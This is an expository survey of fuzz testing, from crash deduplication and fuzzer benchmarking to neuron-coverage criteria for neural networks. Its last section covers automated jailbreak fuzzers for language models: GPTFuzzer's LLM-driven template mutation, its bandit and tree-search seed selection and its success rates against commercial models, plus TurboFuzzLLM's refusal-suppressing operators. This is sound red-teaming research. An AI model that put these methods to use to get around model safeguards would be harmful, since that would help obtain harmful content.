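Engineers partly created the clear pass-or-fail signal that made fuzzing practical, by deciding what counts as a memory error and writing checks for it. The checks are incomplete, and each new sanitizer fails some runs that would previously have passed. None of these checks would catch a leap-year function that wrongly returns "true" for 1900.

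### How many bugs are in 57,142 crashes?

A long fuzzing run may produce thousands of crashing inputs, and programmers want to know how many bugs caused them. The usual method, which ClusterFuzz uses, is to group crashes by a signature computed from the stack trace. Testers call this signature a stack hash and often compute it from only the last three to five functions.

*Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (Klees, Ruef and colleagues, 2018) uses a small example to show how stack hashing can both overcount and undercount bugs. Functions f and g both call format, which damages a string and passes it to prepare, which passes it to output, where the program crashes. With three functions in the hash, the two crashes correctly match. With five, the hash includes f in one case and g in the other, so one bug counts as two. With two, the hash contains only prepare and output, so a separate bug in another function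 that damages a string and passes it to prepare would count as the same bug.

AFL uses coverage to decide whether a crash is unique. It treats a crash as unique if the run contains an edge that no earlier crash contained, or lacks an edge that all earlier crashes contained. AFL therefore counts one bug several times if the program can reach it by several routes.

To measure the errors, Klees and colleagues needed the true number of bugs. They fuzzed an old version of cxxfilt, a small tool that makes compiled names readable, and collected 57,142 crashing inputs that were unique by AFL's rule. They then ran every input on 812 versions of the program from its later development history, all built with sanitizers. If an input stopped crashing after a particular repair, they assigned it to the bug that the repair had fixed. All but about a hundred inputs, which they could not assign, came from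 nine bugs.

Stack hashes did much better but still produced 595 hashes for the nine bugs. One bug had 362 hashes for its 31,103 inputs, while another had a single hash for all 568 of its inputs. About 16% of the hashes occurred with more than one bug. A bug that only two inputs triggered had no hash of its own, so a tester who relied on stack hashes would have thrown away the evidence for it.

These errors affect comparisons between fuzzers. On cxxfilt, AFLFast produced many more "unique" crashes than AFL, and the chance of a gap that large between two equally good fuzzers was about 1 in 10 billion. For the number of bugs, the chance was 6.6%, just above the usual 5% threshold for a reliable difference. Many failing inputs can come from very few faults. Perez and colleagues, for example, obtained a high attack success rate largely by repeating one idea.

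### How researchers compared fuzzers

Klees and colleagues reviewed 32 papers that proposed improvements to fuzzing and found problems with the experiments in every one. They then ran AFL and AFLFast for more than 50,000 processor hours to test whether those problems mattered.

Nearly three fifths of the papers seemed to compare fuzzers on a single run each. On nm, one run of AFL found just over 1,200 crashing inputs and one run of AFLFast found about 800, which would make AFL the better tool. Over 30 runs, however, the median was 400 for AFL and about 1,250 for AFLFast.

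Running time also affected comparisons between fuzzers. On an image converter, AFL had found no crashes after 13 hours and AFLFast had found nearly 40, but after 24 hours AFL had found 39 and AFLFast 52. Eleven papers stopped their runs within five or six hours.

The choice of starting seed could eliminate AFLFast's advantage over AFL. AFLFast found more than 1,000 crashing inputs in nm when it started from an empty file, but with a small valid seed it found 24 and AFL found 23. The original AFLFast experiments had used only the empty file. On two image-processing programs, AFLFast had no statistically significant advantage.

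Klees and colleagues asked researchers to run many trials and apply statistical tests, try several seeds, fuzz for at least 24 hours, and count known bugs rather than crashes. They also called for a shared benchmark, because the papers had mostly tested a handful of programs that each team picked itself. Six years later, *SoK* (2024) examined a random sample of 150 of the 289 fuzzing papers published at leading conferences between 2018 and 2023, and found that many still did not follow the advice on statistics.

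### Does more coverage mean more bugs?

Counting bugs is slow, and a good fuzzer may find none in a well-tested program. Fourteen of the 32 papers therefore measured code coverage. The argument for coverage is that a test can't expose a bug in code it never runs. But a test can run a faulty line and still miss the fault, as mutation testing shows.

In 2014 Laura Inozemtseva and Reid Holmes examined the link between coverage and fault detection in ordinary test suites in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*. They assembled 31,000 suites for five large Java programs and measured how well each one detected planted faults. Larger suites covered more code and caught more faults. Among suites with the same number of tests, the correlation was only low to moderate. Stricter kinds of coverage were no better as predictors.

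In *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking* (2022), Marcel Böhme, László Szekeres and Jonathan Metzman ran ten fuzzers on 24 programs for 23 hours each. Code coverage correlated very strongly with the number of bugs found. But the ranking of fuzzers by coverage did not agree strongly with the ranking by bugs found, so the fuzzer with the most coverage was not necessarily the best at finding bugs.

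The two papers seem to disagree because they address different questions. Inozemtseva and Holmes held the number of tests fixed, while a fuzzer that reaches more code has usually tried more inputs that matter. A strong correlation between coverage and bugs found can also come mainly from the large gap between good and poor fuzzers, in which case it is little help in ranking the best ones. Coverage is therefore reasonable for guiding a search and can reveal when a fuzzer is stuck, but it cannot establish which of two good fuzzers is better. Klees and colleagues had similarly recommended using bugs as the primary measure and coverage as a secondary one.

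### OSS-Fuzz

In December 2016, Google announced OSS-Fuzz, a free service that uses coverage-guided fuzzing to test open-source projects continuously. Within about a year, it was generating roughly 10 trillion inputs a day for more than 50 projects. By May 2025, according to Google's project page, it had helped to find and fix more than 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs in 1,000 projects.

These totals are a poor measure of how much code remains untested. In 2023 Google put average project coverage at around 30%. More computing time alone doesn't close the gap, because a fuzzer reaches only the code that its fuzz driver calls. Programmers have to write a driver for each part of a library, though language models now write some of them. Extra time also helps with some programs more than others. The service gave each project about the same time, but Böhme (2018) notes in *STADS* that fuzzing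 stops making progress on some programs within hours but continues to for days on others.

### Fuzzing as species discovery

Miller and colleagues had written that they could not estimate how many bugs were left in a program. Böhme saw the same problem in ecology. An ecologist who traps insects catches some species many times and others once, and wants to know how many species she has missed. In Böhme's framework, an input is an individual, and its species is some property of the program's run on that input, such as the path taken or the error caused.

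The estimate that he borrows comes from Alan Turing and I. J. Good. If a fuzzer has made n runs, and f₁ kinds of behaviour have appeared in exactly one run each, the chance that the next run shows something new is about

U = f₁ / n.

With 20 behaviours seen exactly once in 100,000 runs, U is 20/100,000, or 0.02%. This works because a run's behaviour would be new to a fuzzer that had made all the other runs only if it appeared in none of them. That is true of exactly 20 of the 100,000 runs.

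Ecologists also use an estimator by Anne Chao, which adds f₁²/(2f₂) to the number of species found, where f₁ and f₂ are the numbers of species seen exactly once and exactly twice. If the same fuzzer had found 500 behaviours, 20 of them once and 10 twice, the estimated total would be 500 + 400/20 = 520, so it would have found about 96% of the behaviours it could reach.

*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that if a fuzzing campaign has exposed no error, this same Good-Turing estimate is an upper bound on the chance that the next input exposes one, because the first error would be a new behaviour and other new behaviours may turn up as well. A 0.02% chance is not small for a fuzzer, since at 1,000 runs a second something new would turn up about every five seconds. Böhme gives the example of a client who wants the probability to be no more than 10⁻⁸. Even if only one behaviour had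 appeared exactly once, the fuzzer would need 100 million runs to support that claim.

The bound applies only to the inputs that this fuzzer generates and the errors that its oracle detects. An attacker who studies the source code doesn't choose inputs at random, and may go straight to an input that the fuzzer would produce once in a trillion runs. Errors that the oracle can't detect don't count toward the estimate, however often they occur.

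The formula also assumes that every run draws from the same distribution, but AFL changes its distribution whenever it keeps a new seed. In the "bad!" example, a fuzzer that changes one character at a time cannot cause the crash from a word like "milk". Once it has kept a word that starts with "bad", each try from that seed has a 1 in 1,024 chance of causing the crash. The risk per run therefore rises during the campaign, but the formula weights early and late runs equally.

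Böhme acknowledged this problem in 2018 and tested the estimates on six programs, using AFL runs that totalled 8.2 months. He found that the errors were fairly small and shrank as the runs got longer. However, *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, which he published in 2021 with Danushka Liyanage and Valentin Wüstholz, found that estimators designed for blind fuzzing systematically understated the chance of a new discovery in coverage-guided fuzzing by a large margin. An engineer who stopped when the estimate fell to her limit might have needed a campaign many times longer for the true chance to fall that low. The paper proposed new estimators that allow for the changing distribution.

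## Neuron coverage and the first transfer to neural networks, 2017 to 2023

Code coverage is a useful signal for an ordinary program but not for a neural network, which runs nearly the same code for every input. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) ran ten randomly chosen inputs through each of 15 networks that read handwritten digits, classified photographs, steered cars or detected malicious files. The ten inputs always executed every line of the Python code, and for most networks a single input was enough.

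Ben Braiek and Khomh (2018), in *On Testing Machine Learning Programs*, trace the difference to how the two kinds of software are made. Programmers write the rules of an ordinary program in code, whereas a neural network's rules come from its training data. Testers who wanted a neural equivalent of code coverage therefore looked at the intermediate values a network computes.

### Neuron coverage

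A network consists of layers of computing units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by its own weights, adds up the results and a constant, and passes the sum through an activation function. One common activation function, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with 0.

Pei and colleagues counted a neuron as covered if its output exceeded a threshold t for at least one test input. For a test set T and a network with the set of neurons N,

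neuron coverage(T) = |{n in N : out(n, x) > t for at least one x in T}| / |N|.

Suppose a network has five neurons and a tester runs two inputs, A and B.

| Neuron | Output for A | Output for B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

With a threshold of 0, input A covers neurons 1, 3 and 5, or 60% of the five neurons. Input B adds neuron 2 and brings coverage to 80%. The tester would then look for an input that activates neuron 4, the only one still uncovered. With a threshold of 0.5, neuron 3 no longer counts, and the same two inputs cover 60%. With 0.75, only neurons 1 and 5 count, and coverage is 40%.

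In a digit-reading network with 268 neurons, Pei and colleagues found that images of the same digit activated more of the same neurons than images of different digits did. Each image activated about 84 neurons, and two images had on average 74 of these in common if they showed the same digit and 46 if they showed different digits. This supports the idea that unusual inputs activate neurons that ordinary inputs rarely do, but it doesn't establish that tests with higher coverage find more failures.

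### DeepXplore

An image has no built-in correct label, so Pei and colleagues used differential testing as the oracle. For each task they took three networks with different designs. DeepXplore starts from a seed that all three classify in the same way, such as a photograph of a red car. It picks one network at random and alters the image so that this network's confidence in "car" falls while the confidence of the others stays high. At the same time it picks a neuron that no input has activated so far and tries to raise its output. The tool maximises

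Σ_{k≠j} F_k(x)[c] − λ₁ · F_j(x)[c] + λ₂ · f_n(x).

Here F_k(x)[c] is the probability that network k assigns to the original class c, and j is the network that DeepXplore is trying to push to a different class. f_n(x) is the output of the chosen neuron, and λ₁ and λ₂ weight the goals.

The search is easier than it was for Korel, who had to change one variable at a time to find out which direction helped. Neural networks are differentiable, so DeepXplore can calculate a gradient, which gives the effect of every pixel on the score at once. It then adjusts the pixels in the direction of the gradient and repeats. Constraints keep the results realistic. For images, the tool may only brighten or darken the whole picture, cover part of it with a rectangle, or add small black spots like dirt on a lens. For Android apps, it may add entries to the manifest, the file that lists an app's components and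 permissions, but may not remove any, so the app still works.

From 2,000 seeds per network, DeepXplore found between 789 and 2,000 inputs on which the networks disagreed. One driving network correctly steered left on a road image but steered right into the guardrail when DeepXplore darkened the image slightly. With equal numbers of inputs, DeepXplore covered on average 34.4% more neurons than random test images and 33.2% more than adversarial inputs. Adversarial inputs are ordinary inputs with changes, often too small for people to notice, that make a network give a wrong answer.

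DeepXplore had an advantage in this comparison because it searches for neuron coverage and the other two methods don't. Pei and colleagues ran a better test of whether coverage is useful by switching the coverage term off. Across three runs on digit images, the term raised coverage by only one or two percentage points. With the term on, the altered images were 7% to 30% further from their seeds, which Pei and colleagues read as greater diversity, but the number of disagreements fell by 10% to 14%. They thought the added diversity was worth the loss because many disagreements may come from one root cause. But distance from the seed also grows when the tool makes larger changes, so the experiment doesn't show that the extra coverage exposed different faults.

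DeepXplore's oracle has the usual weaknesses of differential testing. In *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning*, Sekhon and Fleming (2019) reran the published code and found that the oracle missed inputs that every network got wrong and flagged some that were not failures. They add that a task may have only one good network, or several that share the same mistakes because the same experts built them. The search can also fail when the networks are too similar. In one of Pei and colleagues' experiments, two networks' training sets differed by one image out of 60,000, and DeepXplore found no disagreement within 1,000 steps.

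### Full coverage from a handful of images

High neuron coverage turned out to be very easy to achieve. Youcheng Sun, Xiaowei Huang and Daniel Kroening reported in *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018) that 25 random images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, covered nearly all the neurons of a digit classifier. Sekhon and Fleming needed only two inputs to reach 100% coverage on LeNet-1, a small digit network. They then kept finding inputs on which it disagreed with the other networks, all of which a tester who stopped at full coverage would have missed.

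Pei and colleagues had reported much lower figures, with all 10,000 MNIST test images together covering only 57.7% of the neurons in LeNet-1. Much of the gap comes from the threshold. Pei and colleagues scaled the outputs to between 0 and 1 and counted a neuron as covered only if its scaled output was above 0.75, whereas Sekhon and Fleming counted any output above 0. Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, measured the effect of the threshold on several networks, using the standard test set for each. In the table, ResNet20 classifies small colour photographs and the other two networks read digits.

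| Threshold | LeNet-1 | LeNet-5 | ResNet20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 96.1% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 61.9% | 85.7% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 31.0% | 74.0% | 99.2% |
| 0.75 | 23.8% | 67.1% | 14.0% |

The threshold even changes which network appears better tested. With the same tests, ResNet20 looks better tested than LeNet-5 at 0.5 and far worse at 0.75.

### Finer criteria

In 2018 Lei Ma and colleagues proposed stricter criteria, called DeepGauge. The method first records each neuron's lowest and highest output on the training data. k-multisection coverage divides this range into k equal sections and measures the share that the tests reach. If a neuron's output ran from 0 to 10 in training and k is 10, test outputs of 0.5, 0.7 and 9.2 cover two of the ten sections. Neuron boundary coverage counts outputs outside the training range, such as 10.4 or −0.3, and strong neuron activation coverage counts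 only those above it. Top-k coverage measures the share of neurons that have been among the k most active in their layer at least once.

These criteria are harder to satisfy. For the digit networks and ResNet20, Usman and colleagues found that standard test sets covered 85% to 99% of the sections with k = 10, but 54% to 71% with k = 1,000. Neuron boundary coverage stayed below 6%. The tester still has to choose k, and nothing in the network determines the right value.

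Sun, Huang and Kroening instead adapted a criterion that NASA developed for safety-critical software. In one version, a pair of neurons in neighbouring layers is covered when both change sign between two inputs while every other neuron in the earlier layer keeps its sign, which shows that the first neuron can affect the second on its own. Many more criteria followed. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey, describes some that count combinations of neurons within a layer and others that follow sequences of activations across layers.

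In 2018, Ma and colleagues also applied mutation testing to neural networks, with DeepMutation. Sekhon and Fleming note that some of its operators alter a trained network directly, without retraining it. A later tool, DeepCrime, plants faults that imitate common developer mistakes. Researchers can use such faults to check a coverage criterion, because a test set that scores well on coverage should also detect more of them.

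### TensorFuzz

Odena and Goodfellow (2018) rejected neuron coverage and DeepGauge's boundary criterion as guides for a fuzzer because they considered both too easy to satisfy. Their tool, TensorFuzz, keeps the loop of a coverage-guided fuzzer but replaces the test for new coverage. It records the network's activations for each input as a vector, finds the nearest stored vector, and adds the input to the corpus if the distance between the two exceeds a limit L.

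Suppose the distance threshold L is 1 and TensorFuzz has stored the activation vectors (0, 0) and (2, 0). It discards an input with activations (0.5, 0), which is 0.5 from the nearest stored vector. It keeps an input with activations (1, 1.5), which is about 1.8 from both. Odena and Goodfellow often got good results from tracking only the network's final scores or the layer before them.

TensorFuzz mutates images by adding random noise, and text by inserting, deleting or replacing single characters. The tester specifies the condition it uses as an oracle, and Odena and Goodfellow tried three such conditions.

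In the first experiment they looked for numerical errors, in which a calculation returns "not a number" instead of a value. They trained a digit classifier with a deliberately unsafe formula and checked that no image in MNIST triggered the error. The fuzzer found an input that triggered it in all ten runs, while random search never found one in ten runs of 100,000 samples each. A gradient would have helped little, because no output is "almost" not a number, and a search against a true-or-false flag has the same difficulty.

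The second experiment concerned quantisation, which stores a network's numbers with fewer bits to make it smaller or faster. A 32-bit digit classifier and its 16-bit copy agreed on all 10,000 test images. When Odena and Goodfellow let the fuzzer change each pixel by at most 0.4, it produced a disagreement for 70% of the images they tried. Random search with the same number of mutations found none.

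The third experiment in TensorFuzz fuzzed a small language model trained to write Shakespeare one character at a time, with the aim of making it produce ten forbidden words. The fuzzer varied the opening text and measured coverage by the model's internal state after reading that text. Every reply used the same random seed. In 24 hours, the fuzzer got the model to produce six of the ten words, while random search got one. Both methods also got the model to repeat words.

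These comparisons tested coverage feedback more directly than DeepXplore's did, because the baseline was a search without coverage guidance. But they were small, with the language-model result resting on one run of each method, and the researchers had built in the numerical fault. All three experiments also had an oracle about as clear as a crash.

### Does higher coverage mean more failures?

DeepXplore and DeepGauge had treated coverage as a sign of a good test set. The evidence for DeepGauge was that coverage rose when adversarial inputs were added to a test set. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage*, pointed out that a larger test set usually covers more, whatever it contains. Their initial 5,000 photographs covered 58.5% of the sections in k-multisection coverage. Adding 5,000 adversarial images raised coverage to 63.8%, compared with 64.5% when they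 added 5,000 more ordinary photographs instead.

They then held the size fixed, as Inozemtseva and Holmes had done for ordinary test suites. For nine combinations of dataset and network, they made groups of 500 equal-sized test sets, filled each set with a random mix of ordinary and adversarial inputs, and measured whether the sets with more adversarial inputs had higher coverage. For k-multisection coverage, the correlation was positive and at least moderate in only 1 of 29 cases, and negative in 13. Strong neuron activation coverage did best among the five neuron-based criteria, with a positive and at least moderate correlation in 5 of 29 cases.

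Chen and colleagues found better results for surprise coverage, which Jinhan Kim and colleagues had proposed in 2019. It scores how far a test input's activations differ from those seen in training, divides the range of scores into sections, and counts the sections that the tests reach. One form of it had a moderate or stronger correlation for five of the nine combinations, but this result was sensitive to the upper limit on scores, which is needed to screen out irrelevant inputs, such as a picture of an apple given to a traffic-sign classifier. When Chen and colleagues lowered the limit to exclude the highest tenth of scores, the correlations for one digit network fell from about 0.91 to between −0.23 and 0.08.

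*There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) had already reported a similar result. That year, Zenan Li and colleagues argued in a short paper that structural coverage criteria for neural networks could be misleading. They found that adversarial inputs are spread throughout the small regions that these criteria define, while natural inputs are sparse. They attributed the failures found by earlier tools mainly to the search for adversarial inputs, not to coverage.

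In 2020, Fabrice Harel-Canada and colleagues asked whether raising neuron coverage finds more failures, or better ones. According to Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, Harel-Canada's team showed that raising coverage can produce less natural inputs, and that coverage can even correlate negatively with fault detection. Failures on unnatural inputs are less useful to developers, who would want to fix the failures users will encounter.

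Even a coverage criterion that predicted adversarial failures could give a biased test set a high score. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) points out that high neuron coverage means the tests exercise many features the network learned in training. A test set may do so because it has the same biases as the training data. If neither contains any photographs taken in snow, for example, the tests could activate every neuron without showing how the network handles winter driving.

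### NLC and its review

In 2023 Yuan and colleagues responded to the weaknesses of earlier criteria with NeuraL Coverage, or NLC. They argued that thresholds throw away information about a neuron's continuous output, and that earlier criteria wrongly treat neurons as independent. NLC has no threshold. For a single neuron it is the variance of the outputs over the test set, which is large when the outputs are spread widely. For a layer of m neurons,

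NLC(layer) = (1/m²) · Σᵢ Σⱼ |cov(i, j)|,

where cov(i, j) is the covariance, a measure of how strongly the outputs of neurons i and j vary together. When i and j are the same neuron, it is that neuron's variance. The score for the whole network is the sum over its layers. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, NLC outperformed the older criteria both at judging test sets and at guiding the generation of new inputs.

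Kim and colleagues object that NLC lacks basic properties of a coverage measure, including monotonicity, which means that adding a test never lowers the score. If two tests give a neuron the outputs +10 and −10, the mean is 0 and the variance is (100 + 100)/2 = 100. Adding two tests with outputs +5 and −5 lowers the variance to (100 + 100 + 25 + 25)/4 = 62.5.

Yuan and colleagues had noticed this and counted only tests that raised the score, but that makes the result depend on the order of the tests. If +10 and −10 come first, the score reaches 100, and +5 and −5 then have no effect. If +5 and −5 come first, the score is 25, and adding +10 and −10 raises it to 62.5.

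The effect is smaller in real test sets. Kim and colleagues shuffled each test set 20 times and compared the highest and lowest scores. The gap was 0.8% to 4.2% for three networks tested on small photographs and 7.5% to 10.4% for three tested on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. Calculating the variance over the finished test set would remove the dependence on order, but the score could then fall again when someone adds a test.

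NLC also has no upper bound, so a tester can't express it as a percentage or use it to decide when to stop. It adds up the layers' scores, but in every case Kim and colleagues examined, the last layer supplied more than 89% of the total, so the score reflects little of the rest of the network.

Kim and colleagues also dispute how Yuan and colleagues compared the criteria. Yuan and colleagues assumed, for instance, that an ordinary test set should score higher than a set of slightly altered images that the network still classified as before, and they marked down criteria that ranked the two the other way. Kim and colleagues tested this assumption on 101 networks with planted faults from DeepCrime. The altered images exposed 46 of the faulty networks and the ordinary images exposed 44. This difference casts doubt on the assumed order but is too small to reverse it. Kim and colleagues accept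 the other half of the evaluation, in which NLC guided the generation of inputs. Two of them, Kim and Yoo, had helped propose surprise coverage, a competitor to NLC, but readers can check the problem with variance by doing the arithmetic themselves.

### Branches and thresholds

A branch in a program is a discrete decision that a programmer wrote. For example, the leap-year function treats years divisible by 100 differently from other years. In *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2019) explain that this helps a tester because, ideally, inputs that cover the same part of a program either all cause an error or all don't, so one test can stand for many. Neural networks have no obvious structure that sorts inputs into such groups.

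A tester who uses neuron coverage creates the groups by choosing a threshold. If it is 0.5, a neuron with an output of 0.51 counts as covered and one with an output of 0.49 does not, although the two outputs have almost the same effect on the next layer. Zero is a less arbitrary choice for ReLU neurons, because a neuron with an output of 0 contributes nothing to the next layer, but at that threshold two images can cover a whole network. Higher thresholds are harder to satisfy, but the score then depends largely on the tester's choice.

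Getting rid of thresholds also has a drawback. With fixed regions, coverage never falls and the order of the tests doesn't matter, because a region stays covered once a test has reached it. NLC doesn't use fixed regions, so it has neither property. Kim and colleagues think that a continuous measure with both may be possible, for example one based on the volume that the activations fill, but they expect it to need a lot of computation and be harder to interpret.

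The trouble is less serious when coverage serves only as feedback, as in TensorFuzz, where a badly chosen L merely slows the search. Activations can also help testers decide which inputs to label by hand. Li and colleagues used the last hidden layer to pick a small, representative sample of unlabelled data, then estimated a network's accuracy from the labelled sample. They needed about half as many labels as simple random sampling for the same precision.

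## Fuzzers for language models, 2023 to 2025

Measuring neuron coverage or TensorFuzz's distances requires access to a network's activations, but testers of a commercial chatbot can usually only send prompts and read the replies. Yu and colleagues designed GPTFuzzer for that situation in 2023. *LLM-Fuzzer* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2024), presented at the USENIX Security conference, is a revised version with new experiments.

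Yu and colleagues began with a problem that programmers also know, where a fix covers the reported input but not similar ones. One human-written template worked on an early version of ChatGPT but failed on the next, which OpenAI had made better at refusing. When the researchers added text to the beginning of the template, it worked on both versions. They wanted a tool that would find such variants automatically.

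### Seeds and mutation operators

GPTFuzzer used a seed corpus of 77 handwritten jailbreak templates. It left out templates that worked only for a specific question and condensed those that needed several exchanges into a single prompt, so that each test took one query.

AFL's own mutation operators were no use here. Flipping bits or copying blocks of bytes turns a sentence into nonsense, which is unlikely to get past a model's safety training. Yu and colleagues had ChatGPT make the changes instead, with five operators:

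- Generate writes a new template in the same style with different content.
- Crossover blends two templates into one.
- Expand adds material to the beginning of a template.
- Shorten condenses it.
- Rephrase rewords its sentences and keeps their meaning.

Crossover resembles AFL's splicing. Expand adds text only at the beginning of a template because language models often failed to follow instructions to insert it elsewhere. ChatGPT's output was partly random, so the same operator could turn one template into many different ones.

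These operators take much more compute than AFL's, which can make thousands of variants of a seed with very little. GPTFuzzer makes one variant each time it picks a template, and each variant requires a call to the mutating model and at least one query to the system under test. The choice of seed therefore matters more for GPTFuzzer.

### Choosing the next template

GPTFuzzer can pick templates at random or in turn, but Yu and colleagues got better results from a formula that researchers developed for the multi-armed bandit problem. In that problem, a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown payouts and has to divide the money between the machine that has paid best so far and machines that might pay better. For each template the fuzzer computes

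score = r + c · √(2 ln N / (n + 1)),

and it mutates the template with the highest score. Here r is the template's average reward, N is the number of rounds so far, n is the number of times the fuzzer has chosen this template, and c is a constant. The reward is based on how often the resulting prompts succeed.

Suppose N is 100 and c is 0.5. A template with an average reward of 0.4 that the fuzzer has chosen 40 times scores 0.4 + 0.5 · √(9.21/41), or 0.64. A template with an average reward of 0.2 that it has chosen only 4 times scores 0.2 + 0.5 · √(9.21/5), or 0.88, so the fuzzer picks the weaker one. If the weaker template's average stays at 0.2 and no other template scores higher in the meantime, the fuzzer returns to the stronger one after choosing the weaker one 12 times in total.

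Unlike AFLFast's schedule, which takes account of the paths that inputs follow, the bandit formula contains no information about behaviour other than success.

Yu and colleagues found that the formula kept selecting a few templates and their descendants. If one template succeeds early, its descendants tend to succeed too, and the fuzzer neglects the rest of the pool. They replaced the formula with a variant of Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play board games. The human templates form the first level of a tree, and each successful mutant is added as a child of the template it came from. In each round the fuzzer starts at the root and repeatedly moves to the child with the best score until it reaches the end of a branch.

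The fuzzer changes the standard method in two ways. After each step down the tree, it has a 10% chance of stopping and mutating the template it has reached, since it would otherwise never return to a template that already has offspring. It also discourages long lines of descent by subtracting 0.1 from the reward for every template on the path, including the root, though a success always receives at least 0.2. A mutant that succeeds on 90% of the questions receives 0.5 at the end of a path of four templates, but only 0.2 at the end of a path of eight.

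### What joins the pool

The largest difference between GPTFuzzer and AFL is which inputs they keep. AFL keeps inputs that increase code coverage, most of which cause no failure. GPTFuzzer keeps a new template only if its judge, a classifier trained on hand-labelled replies, classifies at least one reply as a successful jailbreak.

When Yu and colleagues labelled replies, they distinguished flat refusals from partial refusals, in which the model takes on the role that the template describes but still withholds the harmful content. A partial refusal is close to what a near miss would look like in text. GPTFuzzer gives it a reward of 0, the same as a flat refusal, and discards the template, which loses information that a tester could use.

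The effect is greatest when the fuzzer works on one question at a time. The run stops at the first success, so no mutant joins the pool during the search, and every attempt is one mutation away from a human template. All rewards during the search are 0, so the bandit formula and the tree search both pick the template with the fewest tries. The language model therefore rewrites 77 templates in turn, without using feedback.

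When the fuzzer works on many questions, it has more information to guide its search. It combines each new template with all 100 questions, and the reward is the share that succeed. With 50,000 queries it can test 500 templates. A template that works on 3 of the 100 questions joins the pool and may produce another that works on 10. The fuzzer uses this reward as a fitness function to select and recombine parents, as an evolutionary search does. But the reward measures only how many questions a template works on, so if a question has resisted every template, the reward doesn't show which came closest.

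GPTFuzzer uses AFL's loop of seeds, mutation, execution and selection, but not its coverage feedback. Yu and colleagues classed it as black-box fuzzing, which uses only inputs and outputs, and acknowledged in their 2024 paper that it has neither code coverage nor crashes to guide it. Its method is closer to that of the evolutionary test generators of the 1990s than to AFL's.

### Results on the models of 2023

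Before fuzzing, Yu and colleagues tried all 77 human-written jailbreak templates on 100 harmful questions. Against ChatGPT and Vicuna-7B, a small open model, every question had at least one template that worked, so there was little left to improve. Llama-2-7B-Chat, which Meta had trained more heavily for safety, answered 54 of the questions, and 47 of the templates failed on all 100.

They then ran GPTFuzzer on the other 46 questions, with up to 500 queries to Llama 2 for each. Starting from all 77 templates, it succeeded on 43 questions after an average of 178 queries. Starting from the five templates that had done best on Llama 2, it succeeded on all 46 after an average of 22. Starting only from the templates that had never worked, it succeeded on 21. The choice of starting templates changed the average number of queries about eightfold, much as the choice of seed had changed the comparison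 between AFL and AFLFast. The comparison with human templates also favours the fuzzer, because it had up to 500 attempts at each question and the templates had only 77.

In the many-question setting, the team counted how many of the 100 questions the model answered with the best template, and how many it answered with at least one of the best five. The table shows the results for Llama-2-7B-Chat, with all 77 templates as seeds.

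| Method | Best template | Best five templates |
|---|---|---|
| Human templates, unchanged | 20% | 47% |
| GPTFuzzer, templates chosen at random | 37% | 55% |
| GPTFuzzer, templates chosen in turn | 29% | 59% |
| GPTFuzzer, bandit formula | 55% | 81% |
| GPTFuzzer, tree search | 60% | 87% |

The paper's main claim is a success rate above 90% against ChatGPT and Llama 2, even when the fuzzer starts from templates that had all failed. On Llama 2, the best five templates together reached 93%, and the best single template reached 53%. On ChatGPT, one template reached 100%. The team scored the fuzzer on the same questions it had used in its search.

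A separate test used 100 new questions. The fuzzer ran against three models at once and kept only templates that worked on all three. The best five templates then succeeded on more than 90% of the new questions with Claude 2 and more than 60% with GPT-4, although the fuzzer had not searched against either model.

Yu and colleagues tested *LLM-Fuzzer* on 100 questions that no human-written template could get answered by either Llama-2-7B-Chat or a January 2024 version of GPT-3.5. With a limit of 500 queries per question, the fuzzer succeeded on an average of 97 questions with GPT-3.5 and 90 with Llama 2 over five runs. GPT-3.5 took about 225 queries per question, or only about three rewrites of each human template, at a cost of roughly five cents. Llama 2 took about 345 queries per question, at roughly six cents.

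The new experiments also suggest that favouring successful templates matters more than using tree search to do so. On Llama 2, the best five templates succeeded on 55.5% of the questions with random choice, 81.7% with the bandit formula and 85.0% with the modified tree search. The 3.3-point gap between the last two is about the size of the standard deviation between runs, 3.6 points. Standard tree search, without the team's changes, reached 78.4%, slightly less than the simpler bandit formula.

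GPTFuzzer seems to depend more on having a variety of mutation operators than on any particular one. In 2023, it did much worse with a single operator. The best five templates reached an attack success rate of 49% with shorten alone, hardly above the unchanged human templates, and 72% with crossover alone. In 2024, removing any one operator from the full set lowered the rate by less than six points.

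Yu and colleagues also listed limits of their fuzzer. Because every template descends from human-written ones, the output often shares their expressions and structure, and the fuzzer rarely finds a new kind of attack. The fuzzer leaves the harmful question unchanged, so a simple keyword filter might catch it. It also sends so many queries that a provider could notice and block it.

### TurboFuzzLLM

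Engineers at Amazon Web Services ran into different problems when they tried to use GPTFuzzer in practice. *TURBOFUZZLLM* (Goel, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPTFuzzer's templates often succeeded on the same easy questions and left the harder ones unanswered. GPTFuzzer also tested every new template on every question, even when the template was plainly useless.

With 200 questions and a budget of 4,000 queries, a fuzzer that tests each template on every question can test only about 20 templates. TurboFuzzLLM drops a template if it fails on the first 10% of the questions, taken in random order, so a useless template uses 20 queries instead of 200. It also stops testing a question once any template has succeeded on it. It tries the human-written templates unchanged before mutating any.

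Goel and colleagues added five mutation operators. Two attach fixed wording that makes a refusal less likely, and need no language model. One adds material at the end of a template. The other two give the mutating model examples of what has worked. One of them gives the model a successful template and the human-written template it descended from, and has it apply the same change to a third template. This can spread a successful change from one family of templates to another in a single step.

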